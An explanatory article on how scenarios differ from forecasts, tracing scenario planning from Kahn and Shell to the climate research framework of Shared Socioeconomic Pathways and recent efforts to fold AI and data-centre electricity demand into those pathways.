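# Scenario frameworks for the socioeconomic futures of AI, and their use in forecasting

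## What is a scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

A scenario is an internally consistent account of how the future could unfold under stated assumptions, with no claim that it will. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how probable it is, that someone can later check. Planners usually write scenarios in sets, so that a government or company can consider how a decision would fare in several futures, not only the one it expects. The method grew out of American nuclear strategy and the oil industry. Climate research now relies on it, and governments and research institutes have begun to apply it to artificial intelligence (AI).

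A forecast is an estimate of how likely something is to happen. For example, Metaculus is a website that pools the predictions of many forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, reports that in early 2026 the site's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) was about 2033. The forecasters therefore gave less than even odds that AGI would arrive by the end of 2030, and on 1 January 2031 anyone can compare that estimate with what happened.

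*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, describes five futures. In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows after 2028, a market correction that year drags on growth, and by 2030 AI writes nearly all code but still struggles with open-ended work. Few people outside certain junior roles lose their jobs. In "Take-Off", leading systems outperform expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. The two cannot both come true, and the Office does not claim that either will. It did not assess how likely each scenario is, so it would not be wrong if 2028 passed without a market correction.

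A forecast that gives an event a probability can be scored once the outcome is known. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent earns 0.25. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it 81 percent and another quarter only 30 percent. If AI solves one by then, an answer of 81 percent scores 0.036 and an answer of 30 percent scores 0.49. If it does not, the scores are 0.656 and 0.09. One event is weak evidence of skill, but the Slow Burn scenario cannot be scored this way at all because it has no probability.

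Making a forecast checkable can mean narrowing the question. "Reaching AGI" is too vague to settle, so Metaculus has to define a concrete test. Sarma and colleagues think this narrower test probably makes Metaculus's forecast dates earlier than those in expert surveys.

### Terms between the two

Many statements about AI fall between a scenario like Slow Burn and a forecast like the Metaculus median. One kind is a projection, which works out what follows if a stated assumption holds. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that AI agents complete about half the time, based on how long human professionals need for them. The Government Office for Science gives that length as roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. If it doubles every *d* months, then *t* months after February 2026 it equals 12 × 2^(*t*/*d*) hours. With *d* =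 7, the average pace that Sarma and colleagues report for 2019 to 2025, it reaches a working month of about 167 hours in spring 2028. With *d* = 3, close to the pace between the two measurements above, it does so in early 2027. Both dates are projections, and someone can calculate them without believing either. Climate scientists use the word in much the same way. In CPUC's *Reference sheet of climate adaptation terms*, a glossary from California's utilities regulator, a climate projection is a simulated response to an emissions scenario, and it depends on assumptions that may or may not come true.

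A conditional forecast predicts an outcome assuming that some other event or scenario occurs. For example, a forecaster might say that if the supply of AI chips stops growing in 2028, there is a 20 percent chance that an AI system will complete a month-long software project unaided by the end of 2030. If chip supply keeps growing, the forecast is not scored. Sarma and colleagues want more questions of this kind because an official can't tell from an unconditional forecast of 20 percent whether any particular action would change the probability.

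The scenarios in a set differ in how their drivers, the factors that shape the future, develop. The Government Office for Science calls these drivers "critical uncertainties" and uses six: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. It scores each from 1 to 5 in every scenario, and a driver with a defined scale like this is a parameter. For instance, the Slow Burn scenario has a 1 for adoption, which still means that people use AI widely, but they tightly limit what it can do on its own.

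A reference scenario leaves out the policy under study, so that analysts can measure the policy's effect against it. All five of the Office's futures omit any intervention by the British government. A department could take one with heavy job losses, add a retraining scheme, and compare the outcomes. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC 2014) calls its equivalents "baseline scenarios" and describes them as counterfactuals, not predictions. Its baselines include policies that are already law, however, so readers should check which convention an AI scenario follows before comparing it with another.

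The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios* arranges the main terms by confidence. Writers usually claim the most confidence for a prediction or forecast, less for a projection, and the least for a scenario. But a scenario still has to seem likely enough to justify busy people's time, so choosing one involves a rough judgement of probability. Whether scenario builders should put numbers on that judgement is disputed.

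The usual reason for accepting so little confidence is deep uncertainty. With ordinary risk, a planner knows the possible outcomes and has some basis for estimating their odds. Under deep uncertainty, according to the Government Office for Science, even the range of possibilities is unknown. In *Scenarios* (1985), Pierre Wack, who led the scenario team at the oil company Shell in the 1970s, described managers who were comfortable gambling $50 million on an exploratory well. They didn't know what the drill would find, but they could reason from geological theory, survey data and similar rock formations. They had nothing like that for the future of the oil market. Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, makes the same point about AI. Forecasters like to start from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before, but there are no earlier transitions to advanced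 AI to count.

The Office goes further and holds that more data cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. That seems too strong for AI. We will learn from data whether progress slows after 2028, though it may come too late for anyone who has to decide now.

### Kahn, Shell and the oil shock

The term "scenario" comes from film. In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, a young defence analyst at RAND, began telling short stories about how hostile countries might use nuclear weapons. Kahn socialised with screenwriters near RAND's California offices, and one of them, Leo Rosten, suggested calling the stories "scenarios", according to strategy+business' *The man who saw the future*. RAND also ran crisis games in which players had to respond to a scenario, meaning a sketch of a nasty but plausible situation.

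Kahn used "scenario" to mean a hypothetical sequence of events. *The Use of Scenarios*, published by the Hudson Institute, which Kahn founded, defends scenarios against the charge that they lose touch with reality. It argues that the analyst "is dealing with the unknown", so critics cannot be sure what reality will turn out to be, and that writing out a sequence forces the analyst to consider details that an abstract discussion would skip. It adds that analysts should not consider only the most probable behaviour, because history regularly produces events that observers would have found implausible beforehand.

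Companies began using scenarios around 1970. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, credits two of them with changing what "scenario" meant. Ian Wilson's team at General Electric wrote four alternative futures for the American consumer market in 1980, and Wack's team at Shell wrote alternative futures for oil. Both teams focused much more on where the world might end up than on how it would get there. General Electric assigned probabilities to its futures, but Shell refused to.

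By the early 1970s, Shell's managers had stopped trusting the company's ordinary forecasting system, a computerised planning exercise that looked six years ahead. Wack and a colleague, Ted Newland, studied what each oil-producing country wanted. They concluded that countries such as Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than they could usefully spend and would have good reason to leave oil in the ground. Their scenarios of September 1972 included one family in which supply ran short and prices jumped. A second family, in which enough oil kept flowing, was meant largely to show managers how much luck that would take. One version required three very unlikely developments at once, including producers willing to deplete their reserves to suit their customers.

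The embargo and the price shock came in the autumn of 1973, two years before the date in the scenarios. Shell was better prepared than its rivals, though less so than is often claimed. Wack estimated that no more than a third of its critical decision centres had really acted on the scenarios, and most of what is known about the episode comes from Shell insiders. This most celebrated success of scenario planning was also rather close to a forecast, because by 1973 Wack's team had come to regard the shock as "predetermined" rather than as one possibility among several, with only its timing, its size and people's reactions in doubt.

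### The two-by-two grid

Many people know scenario planning as a grid. The planner picks two drivers, names two contrasting outcomes for each, crosses them, and writes a story for each of the four cells. An AI version could cross the pace of progress (slow or fast) with control of the best systems (a few firms or many). The fast-and-concentrated cell resembles the Government Office for Science's "Take-Off", and the slow-and-open cell resembles its "Open Frontier". A grid also helps planners spot missing combinations. For example, none of the Office's five futures combines fast progress with wide access.

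Crossing drivers also reveals interactions that a planner would miss by considering each driver separately. Convergence Analysis, for example, crosses three dates for AGI with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe. Someone might generally prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in 5, but prefer the earlier date if making AI safe turns out to be easy.

Accounts of the grid's origin conflict. *The current state of scenario development* (2007) credits it to Wack and criticises it for becoming so standard that most practitioners do not know that more than two dozen other techniques exist. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, a history of the Shell team, insist that such grids were never core to its practice and that Peter Schwartz, a former head of the team, spread them later through a consultancy, Global Business Network. Wack's article partly reconciles the two accounts. In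 1970 his group in France crossed two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas (large or small) and the French rules on oil (liberalised or unchanged), and got four scenarios. They found the result useless for decisions because it only restated obvious unknowns and led to simplistic, conflicting strategies. The work that made Shell famous began when they asked what lay behind the uncertainties. The grid also has room for only two drivers, so anyone who starts with six needs another way to narrow them down.

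### Exploratory, normative and single-storyline scenarios

In *The field of scenarios*, Goeminne and Mutombo sort thinking about the future by the question someone asks: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a specific target. Exploratory scenarios deal with what can happen. Examples include the Government Office for Science's five scenarios and the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five accounts of world society to 2100 that climate researchers share. Exploratory sets usually have two to seven scenarios, and the number affects how people read them. When Shell's managers were given three, they tended to adopt the middle one as a best guess, and from 1989 the team normally wrote two.

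A normative scenario starts from a future that somebody wants and works backwards to the present, which is called backcasting. The closest equivalent in AI is what Convergence Analysis calls a "theory of victory", a description of how humanity could avoid an AI catastrophe. Working backwards can show that a target is badly chosen. For example, if the target is to hold the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent, so the yearly risk has to keep falling.

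The single detailed storyline is closest to what Kahn meant by a scenario. The best-known AI example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows one path from the AI systems of that time, through AI that automates AI research, to extremely rapid gains. A storyline like this forces the writer to deal with the details, an advantage the Hudson Institute describes. But it presents no alternatives, so readers easily take it for a prediction.

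The plot of *AI 2027* runs on ideas that recur in AI scenarios generally:

- Capability is what an AI system can do, whether or not anyone outside the laboratory uses it yet.
- Training compute is the number of calculations used to train an AI model. For leading models it has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, and performance has improved fairly predictably along with it.
- Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, public services and households. It can be slow: in American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. ChatGPT, on the other hand, reached 100 million users in two months.
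- Automated AI research means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produces better AI systems.
- Take-off is the period of very rapid gains that could follow once AI improves AI, because each better system would speed up work on the next. How short that period would be is among the main things experts disagree about.

Capability and diffusion are easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

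### What scenarios are for

Scenario builders disagree about what scenarios are for, but many hold that they exist to prepare decisions. Wack thought it was a mistake to look for better forecasts, since forecasts do well while the world stays the same and fail at the big shifts, when a company needs them most. On this view, a scenario has worked if it changes how managers understand their business, whatever happens afterwards. The Government Office for Science has a similar view and wants officials to test policies against all five of its futures. In the LessWrong post *Claim*, VipulNaik (2014) argued that scenario planning is a better way than quantitative forecasting to understand and cope with AI progress.

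Others want scenarios to improve predictions. *Scenario forecasting*, a chapter in an OTexts forecasting textbook, presents them as a way to generate forecasts, useful for finding the extremes even if each individual scenario is improbable. General Electric's scenario probabilities belong to the same tradition. One reader who replied to VipulNaik wanted a more specific question instead, namely when computers will become better AI developers than humans.

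Convergence Analysis uses scenarios both to compare strategies and to identify questions for forecasters. It expects most strategies to work in some futures and fail in others, so someone eventually has to judge which futures are likelier. Sarma and colleagues instead advise officials to use forecasts as inputs to scenarios. They draw a comparison with defence planners, who prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

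## How does the framework used in climate research work?

Climate researchers share scenarios so that their results can be combined. For example, one team might estimate the cost of cutting emissions while another simulates the atmosphere and a third studies coastal floods, and all three need to assume compatible futures. The current framework has two sets of parts. One set, the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), describes how society develops, and the other describes how strongly greenhouse gases heat the planet. Researchers pick a part from each set and add assumptions about climate policy.

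### From a relay to parallel work

Climate researchers used to develop and apply scenarios in sequence. Energy modellers described future population, growth and fuel use and worked out the emissions. Climate modellers turned the emissions into temperature and rainfall, and only then could anyone study the effects on crops or coastlines. Moss, Edmonds and colleagues show how slow this was in *The next generation of scenarios for climate change research and assessment*. Work on the last major set to follow this order, the IPCC's Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (SRES), started in 1997 and took about three years. The IPCC's 2001 report included the first climate results, but a fuller set, along with impact studies that used it, did not appear until the 2007 report. By then a new generation of climate models existed, so the 2007 report contained up-to-date climate projections alongside impact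 studies that relied on older ones.

The SRES scenarios also contained no climate policy, although officials increasingly wanted to know what it would take to keep warming below 2°C. In 2006 the IPCC decided not to commission a replacement and left the job to researchers.

The researchers chose to start in the middle of the chain, with radiative forcing. This is the change since pre-industrial times in the balance between the radiation that enters the atmosphere and the radiation that leaves it, in watts per square metre (W/m²). A standard approximation is:

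F = 5.35 × ln(C / 278)

Here C is the combined concentration of greenhouse gases, expressed as the equivalent concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million (ppm), and 278 is the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide. At 650 ppm the forcing is about 4.5 W/m². A climate model needs the concentrations, plus some data on air pollution and land use. It makes no difference to the model whether the 650 ppm came from a rich world with few people or a poor one with many. Climate modellers could therefore start work before anyone had agreed on assumptions about society.

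They needed only a few forcing levels to work with. Of 324 published scenarios, 32 met the selection criteria and came with the necessary data. The researchers kept four as "representative concentration pathways" (RCPs):

| Pathway | Radiative forcing | Concentration (CO₂-equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| RCP2.6 | Peaks at about 3 W/m² before 2100, then falls | Peaks at about 490 ppm |
| RCP4.5 | Levels off at about 4.5 W/m² after 2100 | About 650 ppm |
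| RCP6.0 | Levels off at about 6 W/m² after 2100 | About 850 ppm |
| RCP8.5 | Above 8.5 W/m² in 2100 and still rising | Above 1,370 ppm |

Climate modellers could run their simulations on the four RCPs while other teams wrote new socioeconomic scenarios. Each RCP came from a published scenario, and those scenarios make different assumptions about society. Moss and colleagues therefore warn against treating RCP8.5 as what the world of RCP4.5 would look like without climate policy.

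Working in parallel did not eliminate the delays. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues report in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that in the next round, the first to use the SSPs, about five years passed between producing the emissions data in 2015 and finishing the climate runs in 2020. By then some of the emissions projections were out of date, and research on impacts came later still.

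### Starting from outcomes

The design of the societal half, the SSPs, dates from 2014. Scenario planners often use two-by-two grids whose axes are drivers. The four SRES families, for example, differed in whether the world was globalised or regional, and in whether it put the economy or the environment first. The designers of the SSPs instead began with the outcomes that climate researchers study. One axis is how hard it would be to cut emissions (the challenge to mitigation), and the other is how hard it would be to cope with a changing climate (the challenge to adaptation). They then looked for combinations of drivers that would put a society in each part of this space.

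The challenge to mitigation depends on how much a society would emit if nobody tried to limit climate change, and on how able it would be to cut those emissions, given its technology, institutions, money and political will. It excludes the climate target. The challenge to adaptation depends on exposure (such as how many people live on a low coast), sensitivity (such as how poorly built their houses are) and the capacity to respond (such as whether they have a working health service). It excludes the amount of warming. "High" and "low" are relative to a middle-of-the-road expectation for the same date, so a low challenge in 2080 need not be lower than today's.

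Starting from outcomes matters because very different drivers can lead to the same difficulty. Suppose a planner instead crossed fast or slow growth with open or closed trade. A rich, open world that burns coal and a poor, closed world with a huge population would sit in opposite corners of that grid, yet emissions would be hard to cut in both. The planner could easily end up with four stories that look varied but test a climate policy only under hard conditions.

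However, this method only works if the designers know which drivers cause which difficulty. In *The roads ahead*, O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues (2015) call these links the best current hypotheses, and they are less sure about adaptation than about mitigation. The method also ties the pathways to climate change. They acknowledge that a group that started from sustainable development in general might have arrived at somewhat different pathways.

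### The five pathways

O'Neill and colleagues wrote one narrative for each corner of the space and one for the centre:

- In SSP1, "Sustainability", countries gradually put well-being ahead of economic growth. Spending on health and education brings population down, and renewable energy becomes more attractive.
- SSP2, "Middle of the Road", follows typical historical patterns. Emerging economies grow quickly and then slow down, and technology improves without fundamental breakthroughs.
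- In SSP3, "Regional Rivalry", nationalism and security fears lead countries to put up trade barriers and spend less on education and technology.
- SSP4, "Inequality", has a well-educated, internationally connected elite and a large population in low-tech work. The elite has the technology and the power to cut emissions quickly, but most people have little protection against floods or heat.
- In SSP5, "Fossil-fuelled Development", open markets and heavy investment in people produce very fast growth on cheap fossil fuels. Emissions are hard to cut, but rich societies with good infrastructure can adapt.

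Their main assumptions are as follows:

| | SSP1 | SSP2 | SSP3 | SSP4 | SSP5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge to mitigation | Low | Medium | High | Low | High |
| Challenge to adaptation | Low | Medium | High | High | Low |
| Population growth | Relatively low | Medium | High in developing countries, low in rich ones | Relatively high where fertility is high, low elsewhere | Relatively low |
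| Education | High | Medium | Low | Very low to medium, and unequal | High |
| Growth in income per person | High in poor and middle-income countries, medium in rich ones | Medium, uneven | Slow | Low in poor countries, medium elsewhere | High |
| Inequality | Falls within and between countries | Falls moderately and unevenly | High, especially between countries | High, especially within countries | Falls strongly, especially between countries |
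| Technology | Rapid progress | Medium, uneven | Slow | Rapid in high-tech sectors, slow elsewhere | Rapid progress |
| Trade | Moderate | Moderate | Strongly constrained | Moderate | High |

SSP4 had fewer precedents in earlier scenario sets, so O'Neill and colleagues defend it at more length. They attribute its inequality to unequal schooling, returns to capital, and technology that replaces low-skilled workers. AI does not appear in any of the five narratives.

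Most guides to scenario planning recommend an even number of scenarios so that nobody can treat the middle one as a best guess, as Shell's managers tended to do. The researchers who chose the RCPs followed this advice and kept four. The SSP group instead included a middle case, because users of earlier sets had sometimes picked a favourite anyway. The group stated that this case, called "Middle of the Road", is no more likely than the others, but the name makes that easy to forget.

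More than one story can fit each corner. For example, O'Neill and colleagues suggest a version of SSP1 in which people consume far less and the economy grows much more slowly. A world can also move between corners. If a surprise breakthrough made emissions easy to cut in an SSP3 world, adaptation would still be hard, so that world would move to SSP4's corner.

### From narrative to numbers

*The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and their energy, land use, and greenhouse gas emissions implications* (Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers turned these narratives into numbers. Groups of five to ten experts first went through each narrative and made tables of what it implied for the inputs that models need, mostly as "high", "medium" or "low". SSP3, for instance, has high mortality, and high fertility everywhere except in rich countries.

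Demographers and economists then converted the narratives into projections for each country. The population projections break people down by age, sex and education, since better schooling for women lowers fertility. The world has about 7 billion people in 2100 in SSP1 and SSP5, and 12.6 billion in SSP3. The share living in cities that year ranges from 60 percent in SSP3 to 92 percent in SSP1, SSP4 and SSP5.

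The OECD, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria each made their own projections of gross domestic product (GDP). The OECD's version became the default. Average world income in 2100 is almost $140,000 a person in SSP5 and about $20,000 in SSP3, in 2005 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. Growth slows over time in all five SSPs, and its average rate in the second half of the century is roughly half that in the first.

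Researchers then fed the population and GDP projections into integrated assessment models, computer models that link the economy, energy and climate. These models typically divide the world into a dozen or more regions and move forward in steps of about ten years. They calculate how much energy people use, which fuels supply it, how much forest becomes farmland, and what emissions follow. A simpler climate model then converts the emissions into concentrations and forcing.

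Six modelling teams took part, though not all ran every SSP. For each SSP, the researchers chose one model's result, rather than an average or median, as the "marker" that other studies should use by default. Without new climate policy, the markers reach a forcing of about 5 W/m² in 2100 for SSP1, 6.5 for SSP2 and 7.2 for SSP3. The full range of model results is 6.5 to 7.3 for SSP2 and 6.7 to 8.0 for SSP3, so the two overlap heavily. The choice of model can therefore affect forcing in 2100 as much as the choice between SSP2 and SSP3.

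The calculations also showed that the set, though designed around two difficulties, did not cover every important combination of society and climate. Only SSP5 reaches the level of RCP8.5, and it describes a society that adapts well. No pathway combines the most extreme warming with a vulnerable population, the case most useful for studying worst outcomes. Riahi and colleagues suggested filling this gap with a version of SSP3 that has faster economic growth.

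### One cell of the scenario matrix

The scenario matrix has the SSPs as columns and levels of forcing as rows. An SSP or an RCP alone is only a pathway. A full scenario belongs to a cell, which combines a society with a level of climate change. For example, climate researchers usually write the cell for SSP2 and 4.5 W/m² as SSP2-4.5.

In SSP2 without new climate policy, population peaks at 9.4 billion, and both energy demand and carbon dioxide emissions roughly double over the century. IIASA's model, the marker for SSP2, gives a forcing of about 6.5 W/m² in 2100, which the formula above converts to a concentration of roughly 940 ppm. A target of 4.5 W/m² corresponds to about 650 ppm, so policy has to prevent the difference.

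The parts of the framework described so far don't specify what that policy looks like. A single worldwide carbon tax from 2020 would cost much less than a mix of national schemes introduced later, so if two teams chose differently, their results wouldn't be comparable. To prevent this, the framework includes shared policy assumptions, which are standard packages that specify which countries act, when, with what kinds of measures, and what obstacles they face. Under the package for SSP2, countries take moderate, separate action until 2020 and move to global cooperation between 2020 and 2040. Measures against farm emissions work well, but efforts to prevent deforestation have only limited success.

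The modellers impose these conditions and the target, and the model calculates a path for energy, land use and emissions that satisfies both, along with the carbon price required. For SSP2 and the stricter 2.6 target, the marker's price is about $10 a tonne. That looks low partly because it is an average over 2010 to 2100, discounted at 5 percent a year. In other models it is as high as $110. The 4.5 target requires smaller emissions cuts, so within any one model the price should be lower.

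Impact researchers can combine existing climate simulations for RCP4.5 with SSP2's projections of population, income and urbanization, for example to estimate deaths from heat. The emissions in RCP4.5 came from a different model with different assumptions about society. The framework allows this combination because global warming depends mainly on total forcing. Local air pollution and land use could still cause a mismatch, but Van Vuuren and colleagues report that comparisons across many climate models have so far found no robust regional effect from them.

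The matrix allows three kinds of comparison:

- Moving down the SSP2 column keeps society the same and shows what a stricter target costs and what damage it avoids.
- Moving along the 4.5 row keeps the forcing the same and changes who faces it, for example SSP3's 12.6 billion mostly poorer people.
- Staying in one cell and changing the policy package shows how much the design of the policy matters.

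Comparing costs along a row doesn't fully isolate the effect of the society, because Riahi and colleagues chose policy packages that reinforce each pathway's difficulties. For the 2.6 target, the marker carbon price is about $9 a tonne in SSP1 and $25 in SSP5, but SSP1 also assumes global cooperation from 2020, while in SSP5 cooperation starts up to 20 years later. Some of the price gap therefore comes from the policy package.

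Some cells stay empty, such as SSP1 at 8.5 W/m², because SSP1 reaches only 5 to 5.8 W/m² even without climate policy. The cell for SSP3 at 2.6 is also empty, because no model run reached that target. Riahi and colleagues read this as a sign of a high risk of missing the target, not as proof that it would be impossible in such a world, since a model can fail for technical reasons, such as a carbon price too high for it to solve. They add that politics could also block a path that is feasible in a model.

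### Why the pathways leave out climate policy

Like any reference scenario, the SSPs leave out the policy being studied, which here is new climate policy. Building a strong carbon tax into SSP2 would also make that pathway harder to combine with a high level of forcing, because the tax would already have reduced emissions.

The SSPs also leave out the effects of climate change. The SSP2 reference scenario reaches 6.5 W/m², but its economy is unharmed by the resulting heat, floods or crop failures. Researchers add the damage afterwards, and would count it twice if the SSP already included it. An SSP on its own is therefore an unrealistic picture of the future, which the designers knowingly accepted. Van Vuuren and colleagues keep this assumption of no climate damage in their new scenarios and acknowledge that it matters most where warming is highest.

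The SSPs leave out climate policy, so their designers need a rule for what counts as climate policy. They classify a policy by its motive. If a government would adopt a quota for renewable electricity anyway, to reduce its dependence on imported fuel, the quota belongs in the SSP. If it then tightens the quota to cut emissions, the extra part belongs in the shared policy assumptions. Governments often have several motives, so some cases require judgement.

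Existing laws also complicate reference scenarios. Europe already has a price on carbon, so a reference scenario without it would be wrong from its first year. The designers suggested a minimal policy package that contains only existing measures. The reference scenarios of Riahi and colleagues likewise include existing climate policies but no further ones. It is still unclear how to project existing laws forward, since a modeller has to decide whether a scheme due to expire in 2030 will lapse, continue or get stricter.

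### Extensions and revisions

The five pathways lack many things that particular studies need, such as the quality of government in each country. Researchers supply these in extensions, which add detail for a region, a sector or a new variable and must stay consistent with the original SSP. Early extensions covered public health, farming and disaster risk.

Researchers often extend the SSPs to a new variable by estimating from past data how it moves with income, education and population, then applying that relationship to the SSPs' projections. They have projected governance, income inequality within countries and armed conflict this way. For example, if countries with more schooling and higher incomes have had fewer civil wars, the method will project few civil wars under SSP5 and many under SSP3. IIASA offers a separate online tool for exploring such extensions.

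Because the core figures stay the same, studies with different extensions remain comparable. But the extensions do not affect the core figures they are based on. A civil war would shrink a country's economy, for example, yet SSP3's growth figures do not change when someone adds a conflict extension. The method also assumes that the past relationship will hold for the rest of the century.

The official database, hosted by IIASA, has changed since it first appeared in 2012. A 2018 version added scenarios for a lower target of 1.9 W/m², roughly what it takes to limit warming to 1.5°C. The May 2025 version replaced the population and GDP projections but kept the five storylines as the basis, and IIASA scheduled new results from the integrated assessment models for 2026. The figures above, such as SSP2's peak of 9.4 billion people, come from the original set, so anyone comparing two studies should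 check which version each used.

The climate half of the framework is also changing, and Van Vuuren and colleagues describe a new set of scenarios for the next round of climate modelling, with the first runs planned for January 2026. The scenarios cover high warming after policy fails, medium warming under roughly current policy, and low warming in line with international agreements. Their range is narrower than before, partly because the researchers now consider the highest of the old emissions paths implausible.

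In most of the new runs, climate models will start from carbon dioxide emissions and calculate the concentrations themselves. Two models can therefore calculate different forcing from the same scenario, so a row of the matrix no longer corresponds to one exact forcing path. The link to the SSPs is also looser, because the modelling teams were free to adopt other storylines. They drew on several SSPs mainly because the figures already existed and their models could use them.

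## Do the climate pathways already account for AI?

The climate pathways account for AI only indirectly, because the SSP narratives do not mention it. Since 2024, researchers have tried to add it in two ways. Some treat AI, or digital technology generally, as another variable that follows from each pathway. Others vary AI separately, as climate researchers already do with climate policy.

### What the narratives leave out

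Carlsen, Nykvist and colleagues (2024), in *Chasing artificial intelligence in shared socioeconomic pathways*, argued that AI could affect every driver in the SSPs, not only technology. One can imagine software that does office work raising growth and widening inequality, AI tutors changing what schools achieve, and competition over chips restricting trade. If they are right, analysts would need to revise more than the pathways' assumptions about technology. Carlsen and colleagues also think AI has probably reached an inflection point and could quickly make today's scenarios obsolete.

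Rylander (2024), in *How will artificial intelligence influence climate science?*, reports three options that Carlsen considers possible. Researchers could give up on long-term social scenarios because the uncertainty is too great, keep a database of factors and combine them as each study requires, or use AI to help build the scenarios. Most work since then has been less drastic, keeping the SSPs or a similar baseline and adding to it.

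Carlsen and another author of the commentary, Somya Joshi, joined one of the first attempts, *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Fan, Wilson and colleagues, 2025). Fan and colleagues found only one small mention of digital technology of any kind in the narratives, in SSP5, in connection with global institutions. The pathways do assume faster or slower technological progress, but Fan and colleagues point out that this mostly concerns energy technology.

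### Digitalisation as an extension

Fan and colleagues used the standard recipe for extending the SSPs, with digitalisation as the new variable.

Their measure was the United Nations' E-Government Development Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines telecommunications infrastructure, education and skills, and online public services. They had complete data for 62 countries from 2003 to 2020. After testing a range of predictors they kept three, in this equation:

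D = α + β₁ × (GDP per person) + β₂ × (population) + β₃ × (research spending as a share of GDP)

D is a country's level of digital transformation, and α is a constant for each country that captures lasting differences such as culture or trust. The model accounts for about 78 percent of the variation in D, and GDP per person has the most influence. Its coefficient is about 0.00001 per dollar, so an extra $10,000 of GDP per person is associated with a rise of roughly 0.1 in D.

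Fan and colleagues then put in each pathway's GDP and population to 2050, along with research spending, which they estimated mainly from GDP because the SSPs have no figures for it. The results are therefore largely the SSPs' income projections in different units. As expected, SSP5, with the fastest growth, has the highest digital transformation and SSP3 the lowest.

Fan and colleagues measured the digital divide by pooling all the projected values for 2020 to 2050 and labelling the bottom half "low" or "very low". In 2050, 5 percent of people in the 62 countries live in a low or very low country under SSP5, compared with 45 percent under SSP3. The labels are relative, so the SSP3 figure does not mean that 45 percent of people lack internet access. The sample also favours countries that keep good statistics, and it includes only two countries from sub-Saharan Africa, both fairly rich. When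 the model was applied to 180 countries, about 3.5 billion people, or 35 percent of the world, were in the low groups under SSP3, but the researchers advise caution about this figure.

### Why past digitalisation may be a poor guide

A model fitted to data from 2003 to 2020 reflects how countries digitised in that period, by laying cables, teaching skills and putting government services online. It contains no information about what happens when the technology itself changes fundamentally. If cheap phones gave people in poor countries access to an AI system that could diagnose illness and teach mathematics, digital services there would improve sharply without a prior rise in income, but the model would project no change until GDP grew.

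Fan and colleagues checked the model against the 2022 index and found an error below 3 percent. That is a weak test for this purpose, because it covers only two years beyond the sample and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. The index is also a poor measure of AI, because a government can score well with good websites and a well-educated population whether or not AI systems can do a scientist's job.

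Fan and colleagues accept that a breakthrough in AI could break the trend. They see a more fundamental problem in taking each pathway's GDP as given, as their method and other extensions do, because digitalisation affects growth and inequality as well as being affected by them. They suggest exploring AI through what-if scenarios within the existing pathways, but acknowledge that artificial general intelligence might undermine the relationships the SSPs rest on, in which case researchers could need a new scenario architecture.

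### Electricity for data centres

The same approach can produce energy projections. In *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways* (2026), Fan, Wilson and colleagues started from the International Energy Agency's (IEA) estimates for 2030, which include the current AI boom. They then assumed that electricity use would follow each region's digital transformation under the five SSPs.

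How data centres' electricity use responds to digital transformation depends on which past period the future resembles. Between 2010 and 2017 demand for computing grew enormously, but data centres became so much more efficient that their electricity use stayed roughly flat. A 1 percent rise in digital transformation went with a 0.5 percent fall in electricity use. Between 2020 and 2024 demand grew faster than efficiency, and a 1 percent rise in digital transformation went with a 7.5 percent rise in electricity use. So if a region's digital transformation index rises by 10 percent over five years, its data centres' electricity use falls by about 5 percent under the first relationship and doubles under the second, before an adjustment for the region. Each relationship is based on a handful of regional observations, and Fan and colleagues call the method a heuristic.

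Their projections for 2050 range from 1,800 to 5,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) across the five pathways, compared with about 270 TWh in 2020. The central projection for SSP2 is 2,500 TWh, almost 5 percent of the electricity the IEA expects the world to use that year, with a range from 770 to 4,300 TWh. The uncertainty within SSP2 is as large as the spread across all five pathways, which is unusual for the SSPs because they are meant to span the main uncertainties about society. In Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, the choice of pathway still matters more.

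Integrated assessment models usually count data centres as part of commercial buildings, whose energy use they derive from population, GDP and efficiency. Fan and colleagues found that under SSP2, one such model projects 987 TWh for all commercial buildings in North America in 2050, less than the figure of about 1,200 TWh that they project for data centres alone.

Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, dealt with this by giving AI its own sector in GCAM, another integrated assessment model, though only for the United States. Electricity use equals computation times the energy used per unit. If the energy per unit stays constant, AI uses about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, roughly a tenth of American electricity. With rapid efficiency gains, the total falls so low that Kim and colleagues find it implausible and treat the scenario as a stress test.

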